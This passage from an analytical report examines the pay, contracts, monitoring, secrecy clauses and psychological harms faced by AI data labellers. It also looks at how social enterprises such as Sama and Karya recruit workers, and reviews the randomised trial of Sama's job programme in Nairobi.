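Fairwork (2025) separately rated 16 crowd platforms, for which it surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. Translated, which found the multilingual labellers for NVIDIA, scored 8, Appen's platform 3, Scale AI's Remotasks 2, and Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers 0. The platform and office scores are not on the same scale. An office gets its first pay point for paying the minimum wage, but a platform gets its first for ensuring that people receive the money for work they have completed and its second for the minimum wage. Appen's platform got neither point. Appen has since told Silva that new rates guarantee all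 its labellers the local minimum. Scale AI objected that Fairwork's assessment was too subjective.

### From short orders to short contracts

Outsourcing companies tie labellers' contracts to individual projects because a client may cancel a project or send less data than planned, leaving the company with labellers to pay and nothing to bill for.

In Imus the contracts have no end date but list conditions under which the project ends. When a client has no tasks to send, Appen sends some or all of the team home without pay, which it calls "mandatory time off". Appen says these breaks usually last no more than a week and that it tries to move people to other projects. A one-week break costs a labeller about ₱3,700, or 23 per cent of a month's pay. Another labeller, whom Fairwork calls Marites, had gone months without pay and had once received only a week's notice that a project was ending.

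Uncertain orders do not fully explain Appen's use of project contracts. Nearly half of the workers who answered Fairwork's survey had been at the company for three years or more, which suggests that its total demand for labour is much steadier than any one project. Appen could probably offer many of them permanent jobs and cover the cost of gaps between projects, which workers on project contracts bear themselves.

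The labellers interviewed in India described much the same arrangement. One said companies hire in large numbers when a project arrives and dismiss people as soon as it ends. She had also noticed that they prefer new graduates for long projects, because graduates accept lower pay, and hire experienced labellers for jobs lasting a couple of months. Managers told the Google researchers that labellers typically stay for 12 to 18 months. Some companies see this turnover as a way to maintain a varied workforce, though they keep recruiting the same kind of people.

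GIZ reports that some employers in Kenya, which it does not name, set contracts to expire just before workers qualify for regular benefits. That would be a way to avoid legal duties rather than a response to clients. Participants in GIZ's meeting on Africa said that several layers of subcontracting left some workers unsure who was responsible for their wages.

Clients can also leave for reasons unrelated to the labelling. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI. According to Silva, Google then cut its ties with Scale AI, apparently to keep its plans from a competitor. Google had reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue. A month later Scale AI announced it was cutting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI says there is no evidence that Meta's investment affected its labellers' earnings or opportunities, and the job cuts alone do not show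 that it did.

### From rejected work to unpaid work

Clients on crowd platforms can refuse to pay for work they judge poor, so a labeller usually finishes a task before knowing whether it will pay. Fairwork found adequate protection against this and other kinds of non-payment on only seven of the 16 platforms, all of which make clients deposit the money before work starts. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, and Terawork now also let workers redo a rejected job at least once.

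A platform can withhold a larger sum by closing an account. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Indian labeller on Outlier who worked about five hours a day for three days and earned roughly $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the account for an alleged breach of its policy and paid nothing. The labeller could not get a proper explanation, and Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the labeller broke a rule.

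Salaried office labellers lose time instead of pay when their work contains errors. At the Indian companies, a checker collects each day's work and sends back the errors, which the labeller must correct first thing next morning. The corrections do not count towards that day's target. If the target is 65 images in eight hours, five returned images would add about 37 minutes, assuming each takes as long to fix as to label. The labellers who worked extra hours told the Google researchers that they were not paid for them.

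The labeller loses that time even when the client caused the mistake. One client rejected a batch because the labellers had not separated dry grass from gravel, though the instructions had never asked them to. A labeller pointed out that the distinction sometimes made no difference, for example when a fence would keep the car off the verge. His managers attributed the objection to laziness.

### How targets and monitoring set the pace

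Indian companies commonly set a daily target by giving a sample of new data to their best, middling and worst labellers and averaging how much they finish in a given time. Some of the team start below the target, and the company raises it once most people can reach it. One labeller's quota rose from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, then 65. Labellers had no say in the number, and the same quota could apply to drawing boxes round objects and to the much slower work of marking every part of an image, so they hoped for easy tasks.

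Workers also have to meet accuracy targets. Three rounds of checking brought the finished data to about 98 per cent accuracy, and some companies demanded no errors at all. GIZ, relying partly on Equidem, describes thresholds of 98 or 99 per cent elsewhere, and reports that some workers who fall short lose bonuses that make up 50 to 70 per cent of their pay. In the Philippines, a whole team can lose its days off if one member misses a target, so colleagues begin to police one another. GIZ often discusses moderators and labellers together, so it is unclear how many labellers face penalties this severe.

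Monitoring lets managers enforce the pace minute by minute. On some Appen projects in Imus, software counts "tool time", the time a worker spends submitting tasks, and starts to record idleness after two minutes without activity. On certain projects, workers get their 30-minute paid break only if they log eight full hours. Marites told Fairwork that labellers who go to the toilet ask colleagues to click their mouse for them. Carlos said the company expects workers to make up time lost to power cuts with overtime. Appen's list of changes includes ending Time Doctor but not ending tool time.

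In Imus, managers do some of this themselves by walking the floor, and one of Carlos's colleagues received a warning for resting his eyes. But workers can also talk to a human supervisor, which may not be possible on a platform that manages people mainly through scores. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026) recounts the case of a worker under strain who was able to discuss a lighter workload with a supervisor.

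### How secrecy clauses weaken bargaining

Many labellers sign non-disclosure agreements, which clients legitimately use to protect unreleased products and private data. But labellers often do not know exactly what the agreements forbid, so they keep quiet about their pay, hours and health as well. This makes it harder to compare terms with colleagues, collect evidence for a complaint or get help from a union.

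When Equidem looked for people to interview, 75 of the 105 workers it approached in Colombia and 68 of the 110 in Kenya declined, according to *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, 2025). Organisers and union leaders blamed non-disclosure agreements. They know the workers well, but they also campaign against such agreements, and some workers may have refused for lack of time or for fear of losing their jobs, whatever they had signed. Because about two-thirds refused, the people Equidem did interview may not be typical.

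Clients help to spread non-disclosure agreements. Silva found that Amazon, which recommends labelling companies to its cloud customers, checks the companies' cybersecurity and whether their staff sign these agreements, but found no sign that it checks working conditions. Amazon says its supply-chain standards require all suppliers to treat workers with dignity. Silva also cites a report by Intercept Brasil that a crowd platform used by Google made workers give up the right to take legal action as a group. Silva relied on published reports rather than a collection of contracts, so this evidence doesn't establish how many labellers have signed such clauses.

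### What disturbing material does

Most accounts of psychological harm come from content moderators. A moderator in Imus said images from the work came back in dreams, in conversations and during household chores. Another remembered them when off duty but had grown used to the work and said the company provided support.

Labellers can face the same material. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia describes spending eight hours a day in Kenya labelling pornography frame by frame. He then started a second job, writing sexual messages to strangers as the person behind a chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder and had difficulty having sex with his wife. Because the two jobs overlapped, it is unclear how much of this harm came from the labelling. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better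 mental health care.

Other job rules can make exposure to disturbing content worse. Appen lets moderators blur images, but they have to remove the blur if they cannot otherwise judge the content correctly. GIZ reports that in Indonesia, a mental health break can count against a worker's productivity or mean unpaid overtime later. Non-disclosure agreements may also deter workers from telling a relative or a therapist what they have seen. A Kenyan labeller told Equidem that he could share nothing with his family and had kept everything bottled up. Appen's counselling continues for two weeks after a worker leaves, while the union federation UNI Global recommends at least 24 months.

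Equidem's figures cannot be used to calculate a rate of illness. Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, who work with Equidem, count more than 60 cases of severe psychological harm and "another 76 workers" with physical symptoms. Since Equidem interviewed only 113 people, some must appear in both groups. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* gives 60 incidents among 76 workers in three countries. On either count, the interviews are good evidence that this work can harm people, and they suggest some of the ways it does. Estimating how often this happens would require a sample that includes people who declined to talk, and a comparison with people in similar jobs who don't see disturbing material.

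### Why people take the work and stay

Scale AI says that people on Remotasks choose when and how much they work, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. The surveys found that many labellers value flexible hours. Appen says its mandatory time off also gives workers flexibility when demand varies, but this is much less convincing, since the company chooses the dates and the workers lose the pay.

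The industry looks better on pay, at least by local standards. The Imus office pays more than the legal minimum, and labelling in Egypt pays slightly more per hour than the average job there. The Indian companies also offered a fixed salary, a laptop, a pension and insurance, and hired people with no experience. Nearly half of the 25 labellers had heard about their job from a friend, classmate or fellow graduate, which suggests that the people who told them did not think it was a terrible job.

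Most of the Indian labellers felt positive about the work and were proud that AI systems depended on it. One woman enjoyed a video project because it let her see snow. The labellers disliked the monotony, the pressure and, above all, the lack of career prospects. They were typically promoted to checker after about six months, but only two of the 25 had risen above senior checker, and one woman complained that salaries never went up without a promotion.

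Many of the 25 labellers had expected the job to lead to a career in AI engineering. Employers encouraged this by asking about self-driving cars at interviews and testing applicants' programming, although none of the 25 had to write code as a labeller. One did move into data science, thanks to online courses he had taken in data analysis.

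## How social enterprises recruit, and who gets in

Most labellers in the surveys had been to college, but impact sourcing is meant to reach people whom employers usually overlook. Social enterprises therefore recruit differently from crowd platforms. They look for applicants through charities, ask about their income and often train them before hiring. Each step also excludes some people, occasionally those the company meant to hire. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own records and interviews with their managers, and outside researchers have checked only parts of it.

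### How Sama found recruits

Sama had its largest offices in Nairobi. According to S4YE's *Samasource*, a case study by a coalition that promotes youth employment, people heard about the company from charities, schools, government bodies, radio advertisements and flyers. Applicants filled in a questionnaire about their circumstances, and the company converted their answers into an "impact score". Those who fitted the target group then took a written test and had an interview. The company wanted half of its recruits to be women.

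Sama tightened its entry conditions after 80 per cent of its first group of trainees failed. That group included people who had dropped out of primary school, spoke no English and had never seen a computer. It then began to screen applicants, and from then on all new trainees could speak English and do the tasks. Results probably improved in large part because people like those who had failed no longer got in. The course lasted only ten days, too short to teach anyone English, so Sama had to require it beforehand.

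According to *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021), Sama later required applicants to be between 18 and 35, hold a secondary-school certificate, speak English and pass an online screening. Sama reached them through training partners based in Nairobi's low-income settlements. The free course took five hours a day and covered basic computer skills, the kind of tasks Sama did for clients, and how to look for a job.

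The three economists who ran a randomised trial with Sama recorded who applied. In their comparison group, half of the applicants were women, the average age was 24, 15 per cent were married and 61 per cent were unemployed. They earned an average of 3,686 shillings a month, or less than $40. But 70 per cent had a bank account and 45 per cent had savings, so many were probably better off than the poorest people in the same settlements.

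Only about half of the applicants whom Sama offered a place on its training course and also put forward for its own vacancies ever worked for Sama, although more than nine in ten started the course and about 85 per cent finished it. Those who were hired started the job three to four months after the course ended, on average.

### What the intake figures measure

*The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) lists four indicators of disadvantage that Sama used: earlier earnings, previous employment, access to education and neighbourhood. The company surveyed new recruits when they joined and tracked the results. For Nairobi in the first quarter of 2023, it reported that 70 per cent of new recruits had lived on less than $1.90 a day, 76 per cent had been unemployed or underemployed, 59 per cent lived in an informal settlement or low-income neighbourhood, and 30 per cent had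 faced barriers to higher education.

These are the company's own figures, and the percentages it has published at different times do not form a series.

| Recruits | Poverty | Work before joining |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 76% had little or no income | 70% unemployed or underemployed |
| 2022 | 56% below the international poverty line | 35% unemployed in the previous six months |
| Early 2023, Nairobi only | 70% below $1.90 a day | 76% unemployed or underemployed |

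Sama released the 2022 figures in its first impact report as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Much of the apparent jump in joblessness the following year must come from the wording, because someone with a few hours of casual work counts as underemployed but not as unemployed. The gap between the two poverty figures is harder to explain, but it could come from differences in location, period or survey question.

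Another difficulty is that recruits described their own poverty, so an applicant who realised that a low income raised the impact score had a reason to understate their income. Daproim, a Kenyan company that hires university students for online work, asks for details that may be harder to misstate. *The Nexus of Microwork and Impact Sourcing* (Meyers, Minic and colleagues, 2017) reports Daproim's chief executive as saying that the company looks at where students live, how much money their parents send, whether they struggle to pay fees and what kind of energy they use.

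An income test may also admit people who do not come from poor backgrounds. A 24-year-old with no earnings who lives with working parents is poor by personal income, though the household may be comfortable. Sama partly guards against this by including neighbourhood among its indicators.

### Why managers came to prefer graduates

When Muldoon and colleagues visited Sama in April and May 2023, they found that nearly everyone they interviewed in Gulu, a city in northern Uganda, had a bachelor's degree. Sama's guidelines allowed less schooling, and the office had once hired people with the certificate that Ugandans earn by exam after four years of secondary school. A supervisor told them that "now we only hire at least graduates for the associate level", which is the entry-level labelling job. Another manager said the change had happened the previous year. The managers said graduates learned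 the work faster, which saved training time and improved results.

Across all the offices, 30 of the 46 interviewees had degrees. This alone does not show what share of the workforce did, because the sample included team leaders and senior managers, and Sama had chosen most of the interviewees. What managers said about their own hiring rule is stronger evidence, since the managers had no obvious reason to invent a practice that contradicted company policy. The evidence for the same preference in Nairobi was weaker.

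Sama's Nairobi figures are consistent with this, because they cover a different city and a graduate can be both poor and unemployed, as many of the Egyptian labellers were. Even in Nairobi, only 30 per cent of hires reported barriers to higher education, so the hires as a group seem to have been disadvantaged mainly in income and work rather than in schooling.

Sama could choose among far more applicants than it had jobs for. Its managers estimated that at any one time there might be 40,000 people who had applied, 2,000 who had finished the course and 1,000 former workers waiting for a new project. The 1,622 entry-level jobs it created in 2022, a record for the company, would have been enough for 4 per cent of these people. With so many qualified people waiting, a manager who had to meet a client's accuracy target gained nothing by choosing a school leaver who would take longer to train.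 Years earlier, a Samasource manager had described the same pressure to Meyers and colleagues, saying that the company lowered its entry requirements while customers kept asking for higher quality.

A preference for graduates is a fairly mild departure from the mission if the graduates would otherwise have been jobless. But Muldoon and colleagues object to it because it closes the job to people who couldn't afford a degree, who are likely to have fewer alternatives.

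### Charities, franchise owners and managers as gatekeepers

Karya, an Indian non-profit that pays people to record speech and do other data work on their phones, learned early that who gets the work depends heavily on who hears of it first. Its chief executive, Manu Chopra, told TIME in 2023 that when Karya opened its app to everyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from one dominant-caste community. Karya now works through local charities, which hand out access codes according to rules on income and diversity. It had vetted more than 200 of these charities by 2023.

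Chopra argues that village charities know which families badly need the money and which would merely like it. They surely know this better than an office in Bengaluru does. But someone whom no charity knows is unlikely to get a code, and the staff may favour families they already help. Karya's diversity rules should limit this, though they cannot help people in a village where Karya has no partner.

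Outside companies may need a local go-between to gain people's trust. *Social innovations in outsourcing* covers seven Indian companies and draws on 48 interviews carried out between 2012 and 2014. Two of the companies opened village offices but could recruit very few local people. They did better after they made local business people franchise owners of the offices and let them do the hiring. A third company left recruitment and training to a charity that had worked with historically disadvantaged groups for nearly three decades. Another had found no local partner it trusted, but seemed to be running reasonably well without one.

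The choice of recruiting partner probably affects who gets in. A charity that has worked with disadvantaged groups for decades already has a list of such people to recruit from, while a franchise owner has relatives, neighbours and customers. However, the interviewees were founders and managers, and the study did not compare the people each kind of partner hired.

Families can also decide who applies. One of the Indian companies told parents that its office was a safe place for their daughters to work and invited them to visit. That probably brought in women whose families would not otherwise have let them apply, but it gave the parents the final decision.

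Workers at more than one Sama office told Muldoon and colleagues that male managers had offered women jobs in return for sex, or had helped applicants they found attractive to pass the assessment. The interviews do not show how often this happened. If the accounts are right, some women were hired or rejected for reasons that their impact scores did not record. Sama started a campaign against harassment after the researchers presented their findings.

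### Certificates, phones and languages

Karya's app has few of Sama's entry conditions. People work at home, in their own language, and need neither English nor a school certificate for basic tasks such as reading sentences aloud. They do need a smartphone and a bank account, but TIME reports that even poor villagers in India commonly have access to both. One student TIME met had initially assumed that Karya was a scam, and Chopra said this was a common first reaction, which is another reason to have a familiar charity make the offer.

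As a result, Karya's workforce is much larger than Sama's and has a higher share of women. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* reports 134,565 workers across all 28 Indian states by January 2026, 58.1 per cent of them women. By July the total had passed 200,000. Karya describes the average worker as a woman in her early twenties who left school after Class 11 or 12, the last two years of secondary school. It also says that 72 per cent had no income of their own beforehand and that nearly a third were enrolled in a government welfare scheme. All of these figures come from Karya itself.

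Having no income of one's own is a weak sign of poverty in India, where many married women do no paid work. The four workers profiled on Karya's website include a pharmacist, whose husband was also earning for most of the time, and an electrical engineer with a postgraduate diploma in management who had stopped work to bring up her children. Karya presumably chose them for their good stories, so they may not be typical. But they show that work done from home attracts educated women who are stuck at home as well as the rural poor. Both groups may be worth helping, but hiring people from one does not help the other.

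Clients' needs also affect whom Karya recruits. It recruited about 48,000 people in 33 districts for Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects, because the client needed speech from many places. For Project Sanmati, which dealt with gender bias in six languages, it worked with 20,000 low-income women in eight states. A company that labels street scenes for self-driving cars has no such reason to hire from many places or groups, since anyone with good eyesight and clear instructions can do the work.

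Companies whose staff work remotely on computers exclude more people than Karya does. Daproim avoids the cost of equipment by hiring students who can use their university's computer labs, so all its recruits must already have a university place. CloudFactory, which hires remote workers in Nepal and Kenya, offers them affordable loans for equipment or internet access. This allows people without a computer to join, but they must repay the debt from their earnings.

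DataWorks, at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, has almost no entry requirements. It employs adults with little or no technical background, from communities under-represented in computing, to clean, organise and label data for charities, businesses and researchers. Its first four workers, all part-time, came through Raising Expectations, a mentoring and tutoring charity in west Atlanta, according to Georgia Tech's *Collaborative Startup Helping People in Disadvantaged Communities Learn Entry-level Data Science Skills*. The jobs later became full-time and lasted a year.

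*A Window into DataWorks* (Karki, Priest and colleagues, 2025) describes the 15 people DataWorks had employed over four years. All were Black Americans or other people of colour, and most had not taken the usual route through a bachelor's degree. They had worked in construction, sales, make-up and the service industry. Their ages ranged from the early twenties to the fifties, although the programme's web page at Georgia Tech refers to training "young people". Sama did not accept applicants over 35.

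Even DataWorks screens candidates for attitude. Its first recruits wanted to learn on the job and had little interest in formal lessons, so managers began to stress the training in interviews, and later recruits were keener on it. DataWorks can do without certificates because it gives people at least ten paid hours of training a week and employs only a handful at a time. The university and a $1.5 million grant from the National Science Foundation, which also paid for research, have covered much of the cost. An outsourcing company that had to recover this cost from its clients would struggle to match the price of one that hired graduates.

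### Who can afford to come, and who has to leave

Free training still costs trainees money in bus fares, meals and lost earnings. Sama paid its trainees $5 a day towards transport and food. Its earlier version, Samasource, also provided childcare during classes, clothes for interviews and money for travel. Many of the trainees were mothers or single parents, and some could not have attended without the childcare. A company can easily cut this support to save money without changing its listed entry conditions.

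Labellers also faced unpaid gaps later. When their contracts ended, Sama put them "on the bench" to wait without wages for a new one, and Fairwork found in 2025 that it still did so. Someone whose family can feed them for two months can wait, but a parent with rent to pay may have to take other work and lose their place. But people with the best prospects elsewhere are also likely to leave. Neither Sama's figures nor the interviews show which group left in greater numbers, because Sama measured disadvantage when people arrived, not among those who remained a few years later.

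The social enterprise Digital Divide Data tries to avoid such gaps. A manager told Meyers and colleagues that it seldom hires at short notice for a single order, because many recruits have never had a job before and it does not want to raise hopes it cannot meet. It looks for vulnerable people rather than experienced ones and offers them scholarships to study for a degree while they work. A graduate at Digital Divide Data may therefore have joined as a school leaver, whereas the graduates in Gulu had their degrees before they applied.

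When staff stay longer, there are fewer openings for newcomers. Samasource's staff stayed for about 12 months on average in the mid-2010s. By 2020 the average for entry-level staff was 25 months, and in 2023 managers told Muldoon and colleagues that people often stayed for more than five years because better jobs were scarce. To keep 3,000 labellers, a company has to hire 3,000 people a year if each stays for one year, but only 600 if each stays for five. S4YE noticed a similar problem in Samasource's training, which reached a narrower range of people than planned because so few dropped out.

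Karya, by contrast, limited how much each worker could earn through its app. In 2023 the limit was the equivalent of $1,500, roughly an average year's income in India, and workers who reached it had to make way for others. Karya told workers from the start that the job was a temporary supplement to their income. It also promised that whenever it resold a dataset, all the revenue would go to the workers who had helped make it, in proportion to their hours, so people who had left could still receive money.

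The $1,500 limit can have affected very few people. By July 2026 Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages to more than 200,000 registered workers, about $22 each. Some of them may never have worked, but the average is so far below the limit that the supply of tasks, which Chopra called the bottleneck, must have restricted earnings for nearly everyone. Karya also seems to have relaxed the rule, because one of the workers it profiles has earned $2,762. It now attributes the success of its highest earners to continuous access to work, which is close to the opposite of rotation.

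DataWorks also rotates its staff, employing them for one-year terms. None of the workers in its early groups found a specialist data job afterwards, because employers wanted degrees or years of experience even for junior analysts. Workers hired without a degree may therefore still need one for their next job. Two former trainees now run the programme day to day, and another moved to a different job at the university.

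### Why a poor workforce may not be varied

Impact figures usually give the share of recruits who were poor, which is a weak measure of how much the recruits differ from one another. Suppose a company has 60 places and 1,000 applicants, 100 from each of ten language groups. In every group, 60 applicants are poor, 40 have degrees, and 15 are both. The company could fill its places with poor graduates from only four groups, or with six poor applicants from each of the ten groups, some with degrees and some without. In both cases, all of its recruits would be poor.

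| How the company fills 60 places | Poor | Graduates | Language groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 40% | 10 |
| A charity sends the poor applicants from one language group | 100% | 25% | 1 |
| Managers choose poor graduates, six from each group | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Managers choose any graduates, six from each group | 38% | 100% | 10 |

The percentages in the first and last rows are expected averages. The charity's recruits are all poor and differ in schooling, but they share a language and perhaps a neighbourhood. Choosing poor graduates gives the company speakers of every language but only one level of education. The recruits in the last row also cover every language, but most are not poor, because better-off applicants are more likely to have degrees.

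Daproim is close to the third row because it selects needy university students. Project Vaani could resemble the last row if its recruits in each district were mostly students and graduates, though Karya's partner charities are meant to prevent this. DataWorks has an unusual mix of ages and former jobs for a group of 15. However, it deliberately recruits from communities with a shared history of exclusion, and Karki and colleagues do not report its workers' previous incomes.

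Sama's four indicators would barely distinguish the second row from the third. Recruits in both would have low earnings and could have similar employment histories and neighbourhoods, so only the question about access to education might show that the company had stopped hiring school leavers. Even that question could miss the change, because a poor graduate who had struggled to pay tuition fees could truthfully report a barrier to higher education.

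## Randomised trials of jobs at social enterprises

Sama's and Karya's records of who joined cannot show how the work affected them. People often apply for a job or a course when they are short of work, and many would soon have earned more anyway. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets an offer. The people with and without an offer are alike on average at the start, so later differences between them can be attributed to the offer. Economists have run such trials with Sama in Nairobi, with Karya in West Bengal, and in Mumbai.

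### How the Sama trial worked

Atkin and colleagues recruited 1,115 people who had applied for Sama's ten-day course and passed its online screening, and randomly assigned them to three groups before each course began. The control group of 281 people got no training, and Sama told them they could not apply again for one to two years. A training-only group of 286 took the course, but learned at the start that Sama would not refer them for its own jobs. They could still apply to Sama's partner companies or anywhere else. The referral group of 548 took the course and Sama then referred them for its jobs, though they still had to pass its interviews. Interviewers phoned everyone about 16 months after the start and again after about two and a half years.

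Between applying and the last survey, the control group's average earnings rose from 3,686 to 13,440 shillings a month (about $130) and its unemployment rate halved to 30 per cent, though almost none of its members had worked for Sama. Average earnings in the referral group rose by about 14,800 shillings over the same period, but only 4,973 of that was a gain over the control group. Without a control group, a company comparing its recruits' incomes before and after would have claimed about three times the true effect.

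| After 2.5 years | Control average | Referral group | Training-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, shillings | 13,440 | +4,973 (37%) | +2,033 (15%) |
| Women's earnings | 10,214 | +6,146 (60%) | −100 (−1%) |
| Men's earnings | 17,219 | +4,398 (26%) | +3,753 (22%) |
| Unemployment | 30% | −10 points | −1 point |
| Weekly hours | 27.3 | +6.0 (22%) | +0.7 (2%) |

None of the differences in the training-only column is statistically significant, so chance alone could easily produce gaps of that size. The differences for the referral group are significant, although the one for men's earnings is borderline.

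Women gained much more than men in percentage terms, partly because women in the control group earned only 59 per cent as much as men. If women had gained the same 4,398 shillings as men, their earnings would still have risen by 43 per cent. Women gained more shillings than men, but the difference is well within the margin of error. In the referral group, women earned 76 per cent as much as men.

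The referral group also moved into steadier work. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that informal jobs made up 83.6 per cent of Kenyan employment in 2018. The share of people with salaried jobs was 32 per cent in the control group and about twice that in the referral group. Members of the referral group rated their lives half a point higher than the control group did, on a scale from 0 (the worst life they could imagine) to 10 (the best). They were also more likely to have savings, and they received 1,045 shillings a month less from relatives and the government, so about a fifth of the rise in their earnings replaced this support.

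### Intention-to-treat

Only half of the referral group ever worked for Sama, and 37 per cent were working there at the time of the last survey. All the figures in the table come from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in each randomly assigned group, whether or not they took the course or got the job. Comparing only the people Sama hired with the control group could be misleading, because Sama chose whom to hire by interview and those people might have done well anyway.

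This method answers a practical question, namely what happens on average when Sama offers a poor applicant training and a referral. It understates what the job does for someone who gets it, because the average includes the half of the group who never did. Unemployment makes the simplest example. If the referral changed nothing for those whom Sama didn't hire, the whole drop of 10.4 points must come from the half it did:

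$$\frac{10.4}{0.50} \approx 21 \text{ points}$$

Atkin and colleagues' own estimate of the job's effect, separate from the course's, is 19 points. This assumes that a referral helps only by leading to a job at Sama. That is plausible but not certain, since someone who expected a job there might have looked less hard for another.

The same division is misleading for earnings, because the training-only group also earned more than the control group by then. Doubling 4,973 shillings would attribute nearly 10,000 a month to the job alone. Atkin and colleagues estimate the two effects separately, and find that finishing the course raised monthly earnings by about 3,100 shillings and working for Sama by about 4,900. By these estimates, a person who did both gained about 8,000, or 59 per cent of the control group's average earnings. Neither effect is statistically significant by itself, so the trial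 is much better evidence for the combined effect than for how it divides between the course and the job.

### How much of the gain was extra work

People in the referral group earned 37 per cent more than the control group but also worked 22 per cent more hours. Dividing one by the other gives a rough idea of how much their hourly earnings rose:

$$\frac{1.37}{1.22} \approx 1.12$$

On this calculation they earned about 12 per cent more per hour, and most of the gain in income came from more work. The hourly figure is a ratio of two group averages, which include people with no hours and no earnings, so it does not show how any one person's hourly pay changed.

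Roughly two-thirds of the extra hours came from more people having a job, and the rest from longer weeks. If 70 per cent of the control group had work, they averaged about 39 hours each, while the 80 per cent of the referral group who had work averaged between 41 and 42. Most of the unemployed people in the control group said they could not find work, so for many the extra hours were probably welcome. But reporting only the 37 per cent would exaggerate how much better Sama paid than the alternatives.

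Sama reported an average package of $301 a month, including benefits, which was about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. Labellers typically worked 22 nine-hour shifts a month, so the package was worth about $1.50 per hour on shift. The treatment group's hourly earnings rose much less than a comparison with the minimum wage would suggest, partly because half of the group never worked for Sama and some people in the control group had also found decent jobs by then.

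### Training without a job

After 16 months the training-only group appeared worse off than the control group. Average earnings differed by only about 600 shillings, which could be chance, but the training-only group's earnings were significantly lower on a logarithm-like scale that gives more weight to people with little or no income. Trainees had moved out of jobs in shops and transport, and they were ten percentage points more likely than the control group to work in the technology industry, which here includes outsourcing and online freelancing. After two and a half years the difference in technology jobs had halved and was no longer significant, and the trainees' average earnings had overtaken the control group's.

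Atkin and colleagues think the course raised people's hopes of a technical career without giving them a way into one, so some turned down other work while they waited. They also considered whether trainees were waiting for jobs at Sama, which had told them they could apply after about a year but kept them out when the trial ran longer than planned. If so, those whom interviewers phoned later should have recovered more. They had not, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out this explanation.

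Women who had only the training ended up earning 100 shillings less than women in the control group and working two hours a week less, and their unemployment rate was five points higher. All three differences are too small to distinguish from chance, so they are weak evidence that the course harmed women and no evidence that it helped them. Men's average earnings were 22 per cent above the control group's, which was not significant either, though their gain on the logarithm-like scale was borderline. Atkin and colleagues suggest that women kept holding out for technology jobs after men had given up. This is speculative, since even at 16 months women in the training-only group had not moved into such jobs in significantly greater numbers.

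The prospect of a job seems to have made people take the course more seriously. Attendance was 10 points higher in the referral group than in the training-only group, and completion was 14 points higher. Among the people whose quiz results Sama recorded, those with a referral also finished more quizzes, but their scores were no better.

### Weak points in the design

At 16 months, interviewers reached about 91 per cent of the control group but only about 62 per cent of the referral group. Atkin and colleagues attribute the gap to busy work schedules, and response recovered once interviewers phoned outside working hours. If the missing people were mostly at work, the 16-month results understate the gain. Since this is uncertain, the later survey, which reached about 85 per cent of both groups, is more reliable.

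The referral group is nearly twice as large as the others because Sama won a large contract partway through the trial. For three months it needed labellers so badly that everyone picked for the course went into the referral group. Atkin and colleagues compared people who had enrolled in the same month, so that a good month for jobs would not look like an effect of the programme. However, Sama was hiring unusually fast in those three months, and the same referral might have led to a job much less often in a quieter period.

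The groups also differed slightly by chance, with the referral group working about six hours a week less than the control group when they applied. The analysis adjusts for this, and any remaining bias probably makes the gains look smaller than they were.

The pandemic matters more. Interviewers spoke to 21 per cent of the final sample after Kenya imposed restrictions in March 2020, when Sama's staff kept working, from home, while the control group lost income. Among people interviewed before the restrictions, the referral group earned 27 per cent more than the control group, compared with 37 per cent more in the full sample. The gain in hours was 13 per cent instead of 22 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Both gains are still positive, but the gain in earnings is about a quarter smaller, although Atkin and colleagues say that the results barely change.

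The smaller sample also gives weaker evidence that the job added to the value of the course. Before the restrictions, the training-only group earned 2,557 shillings more than the control group, and the referral group earned 3,769 more. The difference of about 1,200 shillings between the two trained groups could easily be due to chance. At 16 months the difference had been more than 4,000 shillings and clearly significant, but that survey missed many of the referral group. A job at Sama therefore seems to have brought a large early advantage, but it is uncertain how much of it lasted.

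### People who left, and what the trial did not measure

A temporary job might help people after it ends. After two and a half years, people in the referral group who had worked for Sama and left earned on average about 8,200 shillings, or 61 per cent, more than the control group. Current staff earned about 72 per cent more than the control group. Atkin and colleagues suggest that experience at Sama was valuable elsewhere and that former staff could be choosier about their next job.

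This comparison is no longer random, because Sama chose these people and they then left, by choice or necessity. Selection by Sama may not explain much, because the applicants it passed over earned almost exactly as much as the control group. They should have earned less if Sama had hired mainly the applicants with the best prospects. Selection into leaving is harder to rule out, because people with a better offer are more likely to quit. Former staff were about as likely to be unemployed as people in the control group, so the benefit did not extend to having a job.

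Interviewers asked about life satisfaction but not about the content people labelled, the pace of work or how managers treated them. Labellers could therefore be better paid and happier with life while their work harmed them in ways the survey missed. Most of the interviews took place before the pandemic, and all took place before Sama's later layoffs.

Atkin and colleagues also did not measure what happened to other applicants. Sama had far more candidates than vacancies, so each person it hired from the referral group may have taken a place that would otherwise have gone to another poor applicant. The gain of 4,973 shillings per person referred may therefore overstate how much the programme raised total earnings in Nairobi's low-income settlements. The trial also provides no information on label quality.

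People in the control group went on to whatever work they could find in Nairobi, which was often casual. The trial therefore cannot show whether a social enterprise does more for its staff than an ordinary outsourcing company would if it hired the same people. The Mind and Behaviour Research Group at Oxford has designed a study that comes closer to answering that question. It randomly shortlists applicants for call-centre jobs at several firms in Nairobi to measure the medium-term effects of a job in the digital sector.

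### Offering data work to women who were not looking for a job

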